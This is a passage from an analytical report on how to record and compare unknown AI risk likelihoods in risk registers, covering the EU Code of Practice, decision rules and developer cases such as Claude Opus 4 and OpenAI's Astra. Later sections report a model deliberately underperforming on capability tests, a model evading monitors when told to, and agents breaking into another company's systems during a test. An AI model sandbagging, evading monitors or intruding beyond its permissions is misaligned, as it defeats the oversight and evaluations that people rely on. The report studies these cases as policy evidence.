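If a risk rating omits its scenario or baseline, readers cannot recover it by calculation. If a developer publishes "moderate misuse risk" without naming the harm, readers cannot tell which entry in another register to compare it with. This gap is common. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, and that developers do not consistently publish the documents that describe a model's intended uses and limits.

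Ziosi and colleagues also sort open problems in risk management by cause: a lack of scientific consensus, a conflict with established practice, or poor implementation of agreed practices. Both a lack of scientific consensus and poor implementation can make entries incomparable. Nobody knows the likelihood of H2, and a common reporting form would not change that, but developers could agree now to use the same period. The paper leaves recording and reporting out of its scope to keep the work manageable.

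### Three published entries from the same evidence

Suppose developers A and B have equally capable models, and their tests for H2 give identical results. Neither can exclude any likelihood level, and both rate the severity 5.

Developer A requires a point rating. Its assessors guess a likelihood of 1, which gives a score of 5, and A describes any score up to 6 as "low" in its public reports. Developer B keeps the whole range, so its technical report gives a score of "5 to 25". An editor replaces this with "unknown" in B's public summary because the range looks too wide to be useful.

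Developer A's model is neither safer nor better studied than developer B's, but a reader who sees "low" for A and "unknown" for B will probably conclude that it is. If a regulator ranks the models by their highest possible score, B has 25 and A has 5. Next year B could adopt A's guess and lower its score by 80% without any new evidence or safeguard, so this kind of comparison rewards developers for guessing low.

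The regulator could avoid this by asking A what evidence excludes likelihood levels 2 to 5. If A has none, its entry should be "5 to 25, with a best guess of 5", which is the same range as B's. B's summary also needs correcting, because "unknown" on its own could mean that nobody has assessed the hazard.

### What the EU's Code of Practice permits

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, which it describes as having "systemic risk". The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to meet those duties. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: loss of control, large-scale cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They would therefore have to assess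 H3, and also H2 if its weapon is one of those types.

Under Measure 3.4 of the Code, signatories "will estimate the probability and severity of harm" and may present the result as a "risk score, risk matrix, probability distribution, or in other adequate formats". The Code gives three examples of permitted estimates. The last two columns below show what A and B might enter for H2 under each example, using an invented minimum for the damage.

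| Permitted estimate | Example in the Code | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualitative score | "moderate" or "critical" | Moderate | Critical |
| Qualitative matrix | "probability: unlikely" × "impact: high" | Unlikely × high | Unlikely to almost certain × high |
| Quantitative matrix | "X-Y%" × "X-Y EUR damage" | 0–5% × at least €1 billion | 0–100% × at least €1 billion |

Measure 3.4 sets no common scale or period and does not define "moderate" or "unlikely", so one developer could comply with a single word and another with a probability distribution. This flexibility has a purpose, since methods for estimating AI risk are immature and a compulsory format could force developers to invent numbers. But of the three examples, only the quantitative matrix lets readers see how wide B's uncertainty is without knowing B's definitions.

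It is unclear whether a signatory may enter "unknown". The word alone would probably not count as an estimate. An interval of 0–100% with reasons might count as an "adequate format", although it excludes nothing. The drafters recognised this problem in the Code's recitals, which mention risks where "the lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment". In reports of serious incidents, Samwald and colleagues require signatories to say so if they do not yet have a required piece of information. The Code could adopt the same rule for risk estimates.

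Several other measures deal with uncertainty:

- **Timing.** Signatories estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state their assumptions and uncertainties.
- **Safety margin.** When they judge whether a risk is acceptable, they allow for possible errors in the assessment, such as tests that failed to draw out a model's full ability, and for safeguards that people might get around.
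- **Use.** Their reports to the regulator explain the uncertainties about how people will use the model and build it into other systems.
- **Expiry.** They describe foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold.

These provisions require signatories to explain their doubts but not to express the estimate as a range. A developer can write "moderate" in one part of its report and discuss large uncertainties in another, just as a register of point ratings can record confidence in a separate field.

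The Code does more to standardise the baseline. Signatories must compare two levels of risk: the risk with safeguards in place, and the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. They must also report how test scores compare across versions of the model and, where applicable, with human performance. For the four compulsory risks, they define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities. But each developer sets its own tiers, so "tier 2" may not mean the same thing at two companies.

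The European Commission's AI Office receives the full report, apart from any redactions that national security law requires. Signatories publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and the summary can be limited to "high-level descriptions" of the results. The AI Office could therefore discover that A's "low" and B's "unknown" rest on the same evidence, but outside readers could not.

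### The Code's current status

The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission's page lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Many of the signatories do not make models advanced enough for that chapter to apply to them. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have duties under the chapter.

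The AI Office has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring of models after release. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

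The Commission could make entries more comparable without a new Code. As Mondaq explains, it can require a provider to supply documents and any further information needed to show compliance. It could use this power to ask every provider for the same few facts about each estimate, such as the period, the baseline and the lowest and highest values that remain possible. Providers could still choose their own format for the rest of the report.

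### Risk tolerances in developers' own frameworks

To judge whether an estimate is high, a reader also needs to know how much risk the developer is willing to accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, examined how the safety policies of twelve companies address this. Under its criteria, a developer should state its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm, and then connect that limit to measurable signs of danger and of how well its safeguards work. For example, once a model passes a certain test of weapons knowledge, its filters would have to block a stated share of dangerous requests.

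The researchers scored each company against 65 weighted criteria, giving 780 scores. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The "best practice" column below shows the highest score any company achieved on each criterion.

| Area | Median company | Best practice across all companies |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
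| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition for them. Even if two developers published numerical ranges for H2, readers could not tell whether either range was within its developer's limit.

Risk analysis also has the lowest best-practice score of the four areas, so companies have less to learn from each other about it than about governance. The researchers suggest that governance can borrow from other industries, whereas methods for analysing frontier AI risk may still be under development. Immature methods are less of an excuse for poor scores on tolerance, because a developer can set a limit, such as a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack, before anyone can estimate the actual chance.

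The percentages are based on what companies promise in public documents, which may differ from what they do. The evaluation checks whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and the scoring involves judgement. Two of the evaluators, Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos, were also lead authors on the risk management framework behind the criteria. A different standard could have ranked the companies differently, but the missing tolerances would still be missing.

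### Baselines that move

Several companies in the evaluation measure their risk relative to competitors, which the researchers warn could allow standards to weaken across the industry. In a hypothetical example, the yearly likelihood of an attack is 2% with the models now available. A developer releases a model that raises it to 3% and reports an increase of one percentage point. A rival then takes 3% as its baseline, raises the likelihood to 4% and also reports an increase of one point. After ten such releases, the likelihood is 12%, but each developer has reported an increase of only one point.

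A relative figure helps show how much harm withholding one more model would prevent, which may be little if dangerous help is already freely available. But readers also need the total likelihood, or the change from a fixed baseline. Murray and colleagues' quantitative method, for example, uses a baseline of attackers who make little or no use of AI. When both the total and the baseline are unknown, the developer should report both as unknown, because a "small increase" over an unknown total doesn't show that the total is small.

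Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office met the Code's signatories in July 2026 and told them they may rely on clauses about marginal risk only in exceptional circumstances and under strict requirements for evidence and procedure. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what already exists.

### Numbers, scenarios or capability tiers

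Different hazards may also need different kinds of estimate. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes a meeting organised by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Experts from government, industry, universities and civil society discussed how to sort AI systems into tiers of expected harm, each with its own safeguards.

Their memo recommends numerical estimates of likelihood and severity where modelling is possible. Cyber attacks are the best candidate, since organisations already report incidents and smaller harms will probably appear before larger ones. Where the error bars would be "unacceptably large", developers should use scenarios instead. The top tier would be a fully realised harmful scenario, and lower tiers would be partial versions of it. If scenarios are not possible either, developers should use tiers based on what the model can do.

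This is a sensible order of preference because it doesn't force a number onto every hazard. However, the memo does not define an unacceptable error bar. Developer A might consider H2 suitable for a numerical estimate while developer B uses scenarios, and their entries would again be impossible to compare. Scenario tiers also don't measure likelihood. If nobody has yet attempted an attack with a model's help, H2 would be in the bottom tier, whether the chance of an attack next year was 1 in a million or 1 in 3. A report that uses scenario tiers should therefore record next to the tier that the likelihood is unknown.

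Another reason to standardise, according to Caputo and colleagues, is that society bears the combined risk from all developers. Suppose each of five developers can show that its model's yearly chance of contributing to a mass-casualty attack is between 0 and 0.6%. The chance that at least one model does so is then at most 3%, the sum of the upper limits. If four developers give that range and the fifth gives 0–100%, the total has no useful upper limit, but readers can see which developer's range caused this. If all five write "low", nobody can calculate a total.

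### AI in the UK's national registers

The UK's National Risk Register rates emergencies on a matrix. Its assessors estimate the likelihood of a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, over two years for malicious acts and five years for other events. They therefore set three of the conditions for comparison in advance: the scale, the period and the type of scenario.

AI as a general hazard is not on that matrix. The 2023 edition discusses it under chronic risks, long-running problems that gradually weaken the economy, society or national security. In 2025 the government published a separate Chronic Risks Analysis, which describes AI in words.

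There is a good case for leaving AI off the matrix, because "AI" covers too many outcomes to have one likelihood. But someone who looks only at the matrix sees no AI hazard and may assume that AI ranks below everything shown. Some specific harms from AI, such as a cyber attack on infrastructure, can still fall under emergencies already on the matrix. H2 would fit the same format, since it is a single event with a stated harm. A matrix could show it as a bar across every likelihood level.

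### How readers respond to ranges and words

In 2020, van der Bles and colleagues found that telling people a number was uncertain only slightly reduced their trust in the number and its source. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts on subjects such as unemployment and migration, presented as a number alone, a number with a range, or a number with a verbal statement that it was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, and the fall in trust was mostly among those who read the verbal statements. These results are relevant to organisations that hesitate to publish a wide range because they expect it to damage trust.

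The results support printing "0–100%" rather than a vague phrase such as "there is considerable uncertainty". They are weaker evidence about H2, because the experiments used ranges around a central estimate that was still informative. Readers might react differently to a range that excludes nothing, either seeing it as honest or concluding that the assessors had wasted their time.

People can also mean different probabilities by the same words. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an invasion of Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues, who had all agreed to that wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

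Budescu and colleagues found similar differences in experiments with phrases from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which publishes a numerical definition for each of its terms. Readers often gave estimates outside the official definition, and tended to interpret extreme terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range next to the word in each sentence brought their estimates closer to the definitions. The team later found the same benefit in a study covering 24 countries. A risk register should therefore do more than define its scale in an appendix. If A publishes "unlikely", it should print "under 5% within a year" beside the word every time.

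A similar experiment could test which format for unknown entries leads readers to treat a hazard as harmless. Researchers could randomly assign readers to see H2 as "unknown", as "5 to 25" or as a full-width bar with a one-sentence explanation, then ask them to rank it against the data leak and say whether they would fund more research.

### What to print beside an unknown

Until someone runs that experiment, the safest choice is to print the word and the numerical range together, along with the facts a reader needs for comparison. A published entry for H2, with invented details, might look like this.

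| Item | Published entry |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | Unknown after assessment: 0–100%, levels 1 to 5 |
| Severity | At least 1,000 deaths; no upper limit established |
| Scenario and period | A mass-casualty attack by someone who built the weapon with the model's help, within 12 months of the assessment |
| Baseline | Total likelihood with current safeguards; the likelihood without the model is also unknown |
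| Score, if required | 5 to 25; 25 when software sets an unknown likelihood to the highest level |
| Basis | Capability tests by an internal team with full access; no outside check |
| Version | Model 1.0, entry version 1, March 2026 |

The score comes after the range because readers tend to copy the most convenient number. If the organisation must supply a single score to a dashboard, it should send the default rule with the score.

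A public explanation of why a hazard's likelihood is unknown could reveal which steps in making a weapon the model helps with. The public version can leave out those details and still give the range, scenario, period and date. Under the Code, signatories may remove material from public summaries if it would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information.

### Showing how an unknown became a range

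A later report should show what changed and why, as reports under the Code do. Signatories must update their reports when new evidence seriously undermines their reasons for accepting a risk, and at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. Each update has a version number, a date and a changelog describing how and why the report has changed.

The six-month rule has exceptions, for example when a model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools have not changed, or when a more capable model will replace it within a month. A missing update may therefore mean that nothing has changed or that the developer failed to review the entry. A register should show the date of the last review even when the range stays the same.

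The changelog for H2 might look like this, again with invented details.

| Version | Likelihood levels still possible | Reason for change | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, model 1.0 | 1–5 | First assessment | None |
| 2, model 1.0 | 1–4 | Three years of reliable monitoring of comparable models found no attack | New evidence |
| 3, model 2.0 | 1–5 | The new model helps with a step that earlier models could not | Changed hazard |
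| 4, model 2.0 | 2–5 | Investigators confirmed several serious attempts | New evidence |

A graph of the midpoints (3, 2.5, 3 and 3.5) would mislead readers by suggesting that the risk fell, returned to its old level and then rose. The drop shows only that assessors ruled out the highest level, and the likelihood may have been 2% throughout. Drawing a vertical bar for each version, from the lowest possible level to the highest, avoids this. It also shows that version 4 is more informative and more worrying than version 3, because its lower limit has risen.

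Developers should label any change of method. If a developer switches from a one-year period to a five-year one, a range of 5–20% becomes 23–67% under the earlier assumptions, although the hazard is the same. Statistical agencies handle such breaks by publishing the old and new series together for a time. A developer could do the same by assessing one model with both methods. If the old method is no longer usable, the graph should have a gap where the method changed, and the report should not claim that the risk rose or fell.

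Changelogs would also help explain changes to the policies behind the entries. The framework evaluation found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. Without a published log, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has adapted to new evidence or lowered its standards. The same doubt would arise if H2 moved from "unknown" to "low" between two reports, so the published entry should remain at 1 to 5 unless the log includes evidence for the change.

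## From a register entry to a decision

An organisation keeps a register to decide which safeguards to buy, which models to release and which hazards to accept. The same entry can lead to opposite decisions under different decision rules. For a point probability, the usual rule is to compare the cost of a safeguard with the expected loss it prevents. A full-range unknown has no single expected loss, so the organisation needs another rule, preferably one it chose before it knew which projects the rule would favour.

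### One safeguard under every format

Suppose a safeguard costs £30 million and fully prevents a £100 million loss that would otherwise occur with probability *p* within the year. Without it, the expected loss is £100 million × *p*, so buying the safeguard is cheaper on average when *p* is above 0.3, which is the cost divided by the loss.

| Likelihood entry | Expected loss without the safeguard | Cheaper choice on average |
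|---|---|---|
| Point, 10% | 10 | Do not buy |
| UK toolkit level 2, 5–20% | 5–20 | Do not buy |
| UK toolkit level 3, 20–50% | 20–50 | Depends on *p* |
| Distribution, flat from 0 to 1 | 50 | Buy |
| Distribution, flat on a logarithmic scale from 1 in a million to 1 | About 7 | Do not buy |
| Range, 0–20% | 0–20 | Do not buy |
| Full-range unknown, 0–100% | 0–100 | Depends on *p* |

A range is as useful as a point if all of it lies on one side of 30%. The two flat distributions lead to opposite decisions. A risk score can't settle the decision, because a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 4 give a score of 8, which can't be compared with a cost of 30.

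For H1, the data leak, the expected yearly loss was between £5,000 and £40,000. A safeguard that prevents the leak is worth buying at £3,000 and not worth buying at £50,000, whatever the true values are. The decision requires a better estimate only if the price is between £5,000 and £40,000.

### Rules for when the expected loss gives no answer

Under the worst-case rule, associated with the statistician Abraham Wald, the organisation chooses the option whose highest possible expected loss is lowest. With a full-range unknown, buying costs 30 whatever *p* is, and not buying could cost 100, so the organisation buys, as it would at any price below 100.

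Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, also counts wasted spending. The regret of a choice is its expected loss minus the expected loss of the best choice for the same *p*. The organisation picks the option with the lowest maximum regret. If it buys the safeguard and *p* is 0, its regret is the 30 it wasted. If it does not buy and *p* is 1, its regret is 70, because it loses 100 when it could have paid 30.

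| Cost and range | Highest loss: buy / do not buy | Highest regret: buy / do not buy | Worst-case rule | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, *p* from 0 to 1 | 30 / 100 | 30 / 70 | Buy | Buy |
| 60, *p* from 0 to 1 | 60 / 100 | 60 / 40 | Buy | Do not buy |
| 30, *p* from 0 to 0.2 | 30 / 20 | 30 / 0 | Do not buy | Do not buy |

At a cost of 60 the two rules give different answers. For a cost *c*, a loss *L* and a likelihood between *a* and *b*, minimax regret leads the organisation to buy when

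*c* < *L* × (*a* + *b*)/2.

When the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, this means buying whenever the cost is under half the loss. The organisation would get the same formula by treating the midpoint of the range as a point probability. So in a choice between two options, minimax regret does less to avoid guessing than it appears to, because it treats "unknown" as 50%.

Under minimax regret, adding an option that the organisation then rejects can change its choice between the others. Suppose the safeguard costs 60 and the organisation could also withdraw the model. Withdrawal would cost 80 in lost sales if no attack came, but only 20 if one did, because an attack would have driven most customers away anyway. The highest regret is now 60 for buying, 80 for doing nothing and 80 for withdrawing, so the organisation buys. Without the option to withdraw, it would have done nothing.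 A manager who wanted a particular result could exploit this by adding options to the list.

With the cap of 0.2, the organisation would not buy under either rule, because not buying has a lower expected loss at every likelihood in the range. However, some people apply the worst-case rule to outcomes instead of expected losses. The organisation would then buy, because a loss of 100 can still happen when *p* is at most 0.2. It would also buy if *p* were at most one in a billion. That version suits a register badly, because evidence about likelihood would never affect a decision unless it proved the harm impossible.

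The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise between the best and worst cases. The organisation chooses a weight α between 0 and 1 and scores each option as

α × highest expected loss + (1 − α) × lowest expected loss.

When the likelihood could be anywhere from 0 to 1, not buying scores 100α, so the organisation buys at a cost of 30 if α is above 0.3 and at a cost of 60 if α is above 0.6. In this example α enters the calculation as a point probability would, although it measures the organisation's caution rather than its evidence. Using one α for all decisions at least keeps them consistent, but choosing a new one each time amounts to guessing the likelihood.

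Robust decision making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation, starts from the options. Analysts calculate how each option performs under many combinations of assumptions, identify the conditions in which it does badly, then revise the options and repeat. They aim for a plan with acceptable results in most conditions, even if it is the best plan in few of them. Suppose they find a cheaper safeguard that costs 10 and prevents 70% of the loss. Its expected cost is 10 + 30*p*, or between 10 and 40. Doing nothing is cheapest when *p* is below about 14%, the full safeguard is cheapest above 67%, and the cheaper safeguard is best in between. Its expected cost is never more than 10 above that of the best option. The worst-case rule still leads to the full safeguard, because 30 is less than 40, but an organisation that could absorb a loss of 40 would have good reason to prefer the cheaper one.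 For H2, the help to a weapon maker, this search for better options is probably more productive than arguing about α.

### What narrowing an unknown is worth

A study can improve a decision only if some possible result would change it. At a cost of 30, the organisation buys under the worst-case rule until the upper end of the range falls below 30%, and under minimax regret until it falls below 60%. A study that could only lower the upper end from 100% to 80% would make the register more informative but change neither decision.

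Estimating what a study is worth usually requires a distribution. With the flat one, the organisation would buy the safeguard for 30 without more information. If a study revealed *p* exactly, there would be a 30% chance of finding it below 0.3, and in those cases the expected loss without the safeguard averages 15. The study is therefore worth 0.3 × (30 − 15) = 4.5. With the logarithmic distribution, the organisation would not buy the safeguard, and there would be about a 9% chance of learning from the study that it should, which makes the study worth about 2.5. Two committee members who disagree about buying the safeguard could still agree to pay 2 for the study.

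The rules that need no distribution give extreme answers. Under the worst-case rule, the study is worth nothing, because the organisation can already guarantee a cost of 30, and after a bad result it would pay 30 plus the price of the study. Minimax regret justifies paying almost 30, since knowing *p* would remove all regret except the price of the study. Neither amount is a sensible research budget. I would trust the worst-case rule least here, because an organisation that followed it strictly would never learn whether its safeguards were necessary.

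Studies also take time, and the harm may occur before they finish. An organisation can limit access to a model while it gathers evidence, then tighten or lift the restriction. If the hazard turns out to be remote, limiting access will have been worse than waiting, but the organisation doesn't have to rely entirely on a likelihood that nobody knows. AI developers have done something similar several times since 2025.

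### Threshold rules

Developers' safety policies mostly define levels of dangerous capability and attach safeguards to each level, rather than using expected losses. When tests cannot show whether a model has reached a level, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Under a lenient rule, the developer adds the safeguards only once evidence shows that the model has reached the level, so an unknown never triggers them. Under a strict rule, the developer adds them unless evidence shows that the model has not reached the level, so an unknown always triggers them.

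The strict rule resembles the worst-case rule, but the developer has chosen the safeguards in advance, which limits how much it can be asked to spend. The strict rule also concerns what a model can do, not how likely harm is, so H2's likelihood could remain unknown even after the developer had established whether the model has the capability.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it had not used for any earlier model. The threshold for these protections, which was close to H2, was a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained that its policy at the time required the stricter protections if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model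 was far enough below it.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that when the company released Claude Opus 4, it was still evaluating whether the model had reached the capability threshold for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) and "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related test tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 had improved less and did not approach the threshold.

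Uncertainty was not the only reason. Anthropic had decided after its previous launch that its next most advanced model would have the new protections, partly to practise using them before they became necessary. It restricted the following:

- **Answers.** Classifiers, which are separate AI models, checked what users asked and what Opus 4 answered, and blocked a narrow class of information. At first they covered only biological weapons.
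- **Exemptions.** Vetted organisations with legitimate work in the field could get exemptions from some of the blocking.
- **Model weights.** More than 100 security controls protected the weights from theft. One limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them, and another required two people to authorise access.

Anthropic expected some false alarms and a moderate increase in computing costs. It also said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. This is a good way to act on an unknown, because the safeguards are in place during the tests and the results can still change the outcome.

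Anthropic also stated that it had ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4. So the register entry for Opus 4 would have been "ASL-2 or ASL-3", which is much narrower than a full-range unknown. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the company's policy did not publicly define ASL-4, although Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define it before reaching ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that a later revision had replaced the 2023 policy. Even if that is right, outsiders cannot check a claim that a level has been ruled out unless the level is defined.

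### OpenAI's precautionary "High" ratings

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for several kinds of dangerous capability. In biology, a model counts as High if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) describes the decision to treat a new model as High without "definitive evidence" that it met this definition.

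The evidence was mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, selected ten very hard questions that relied on searching the literature. ChatGPT agent answered four, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. The agent also failed on hard virology questions that o3 could not answer. Seven experts who tried the model thought that an inexperienced user would still need laboratory skills, and that some of its mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. OpenAI gave the rating because its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and several improvements that each looked minor could together carry a model across it.

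OpenAI activated the safeguards it associates with High capability in biology. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision to act without definitive evidence and listed continuous monitoring among the launch's good practices. OpenAI gave its next major model, gpt-5-thinking, the same precautionary rating.

In February 2026, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cyber security. A model is High if it removes existing limits on the scale of cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the reasoning more fully than the earlier cases do. OpenAI identified three skills that past severe attacks had required and matched each with a test. Failing any test was evidence against a High rating,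 but passing all three was "necessary but not sufficient" for one. Passing them all therefore left the rating unresolved, and OpenAI treated such a model as High.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, but it failed one scenario that required evading defences and solved none of the challenges in a separate set from the security company Irregular. "We cannot rule out" is a fair summary of such results. The rule can also exclude a level, as it did in the same document when OpenAI's tests ruled out High for AI self-improvement.

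The step from failing a test to excluding a level is weak because tests give only a lower bound on ability, as OpenAI acknowledges. In biology tests, OpenAI counts a refusal to answer as a success, so that refusing is not mistaken for lacking the knowledge. But Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions that tested its capabilities, and such failures cannot be used to exclude a level.

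OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.3-Codex's strongest cyber capabilities. Users had to log in to use them, and those who often used the riskier ones had to verify their identity to keep access. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that monitoring software also sent suspicious requests to an older model, GPT-5.2. These measures did not affect most users.

Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describing GPT-5.3-Codex as the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity". In the system card, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out that level. A register should therefore have separate fields for the level the evidence supports and the level at which the organisation acts. Otherwise, as people repeat a precautionary rating, they will start to treat it as a finding.

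### GPT-6 Astra

A model is Critical for cyber security if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, was Critical. The table shows what OpenAI restricted and when it eased the restrictions.

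| Date in 2026 | Position | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Critical not ruled out | OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, limited its access to networks and tools, and monitored all its uses as an agent |
| 18 August | Critical still possible | OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some training of its latest models; its largest planned training run and many other Astra tasks remained on hold |
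| 28 August | New requirements in place | OpenAI restarted the large run but held back some smaller experimental ones |
| 1 September | Critical | OpenAI limited advanced cyber work to a group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow |
| 3 September | Released as Critical | OpenAI monitored all external use of Astra with tools, and the model refused a broader range of requests from users flagged as high-risk |

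Between the first announcement and the designation, OpenAI got a different kind of evidence. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on a public test of developing attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen the answers in training. The company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in browser software, and Astra found and used two further flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, Astra also produced a complete attack on a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary account. These results came close to showing that Astra met the definition, which passing a proxy test could not establish. In register terms, the lower end of the range rose to meet the upper end 25 days after OpenAI first acted on the upper end.

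The precaution was right in this case, but a single case is weak evidence of how often "cannot rule out" will turn into "yes". It was also expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to research and estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Uncertainty did not cause all of this cost and delay. OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. Astra was not involved in that incident.

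OpenAI released Astra two days after designating it Critical, because it judged that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. The risk level was settled, but the decision still depended on how well the safeguards worked, which was uncertain. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to get around its restrictions, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have an 83% chance of getting past the refusals at least once, though other layers of protection might still stop them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to, and that its written reasoning was less revealing than its predecessor's.

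This affects the decision rules, because the 30/100 example assumed that the safeguard always works. If it might prevent anything from none to all of the loss, buying it could cost the organisation 130 in total, compared with at most 100 for not buying, so the organisation would not buy under the worst-case rule. To buy under that rule, it would need evidence that the safeguard prevents more than 30% of the loss. Under minimax regret it would still buy without that evidence, since its maximum regret is 30 if it buys and 70 if it does not.

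Keeping a model unreleased isn't a safe default either. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that staff at both companies doubted whether they could safely release some models they had already built. The report relies on accounts from more than two dozen sources, not formal findings about a threshold. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* includes the companies' replies. OpenAI had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". For H3 (loss of control over deployed agents), "do not release" is therefore another option with an uncertain loss, and the organisation should give it a range like any other.

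### When the possible loss has no limit

The worst-case rule becomes absurd when severity has no upper limit, as in H2 and H3, because it would require the organisation to spend any amount to prevent the loss. Minimax regret has the same fault, because half of an unlimited loss is also unlimited. Capping the likelihood does not help. If two such hazards compete for one budget, neither rule can rank them. The rules also give no answer if delaying a model would delay tools that defenders would use to prevent a catastrophe, because both options then have unlimited potential losses.

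One reply is to restrict when the worst-case rule applies. The philosopher John Rawls thought it reasonable only if people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gaining more than the guaranteed minimum, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. Stephen Gardiner later used these conditions to defend a limited version of the precautionary principle. The decision about H2 probably meets all three conditions if the safeguard would inconvenience some users, but it fails the condition about gains if the safeguard would prevent the organisation from achieving most of what it hopes to.

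Another option is to use the chance that harm exceeds a fixed level, which was at most 0.6% for the earlier three-step chain. Suppose one safeguard costs 30 and halves the upper limit on attempts, which lowers this cap from 0.6% to 0.3%. Another costs 60 and cuts the chain's last factor from 0.02 to 0.005, which lowers the cap from 0.6% to 0.15%. The cheaper safeguard lowers the cap by 0.01 percentage points per unit of cost, and the more expensive one by 0.0075. The organisation can compare the safeguards without knowing how many people an attack would kill, but it must still decide what chance is acceptable.

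Other industries base that decision partly on fixed requirements. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cyber security, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. A developer could likewise require certain safeguards whenever it cannot exclude a mass-casualty attack, and use expected losses for hazards like H1. However, Touzet and colleagues argue that present AI systems are too opaque to support firm guarantees, so a developer that adopts the required safeguards has met its own rule, but the attack may still be possible.

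### When every option remains permissible

Some decision theorists reject an option only if another has a lower expected loss at every probability in the range. With a full-range unknown and a cost of 30, this rule permits both buying and not buying, so managers can choose whichever they already preferred and cite the register in support.

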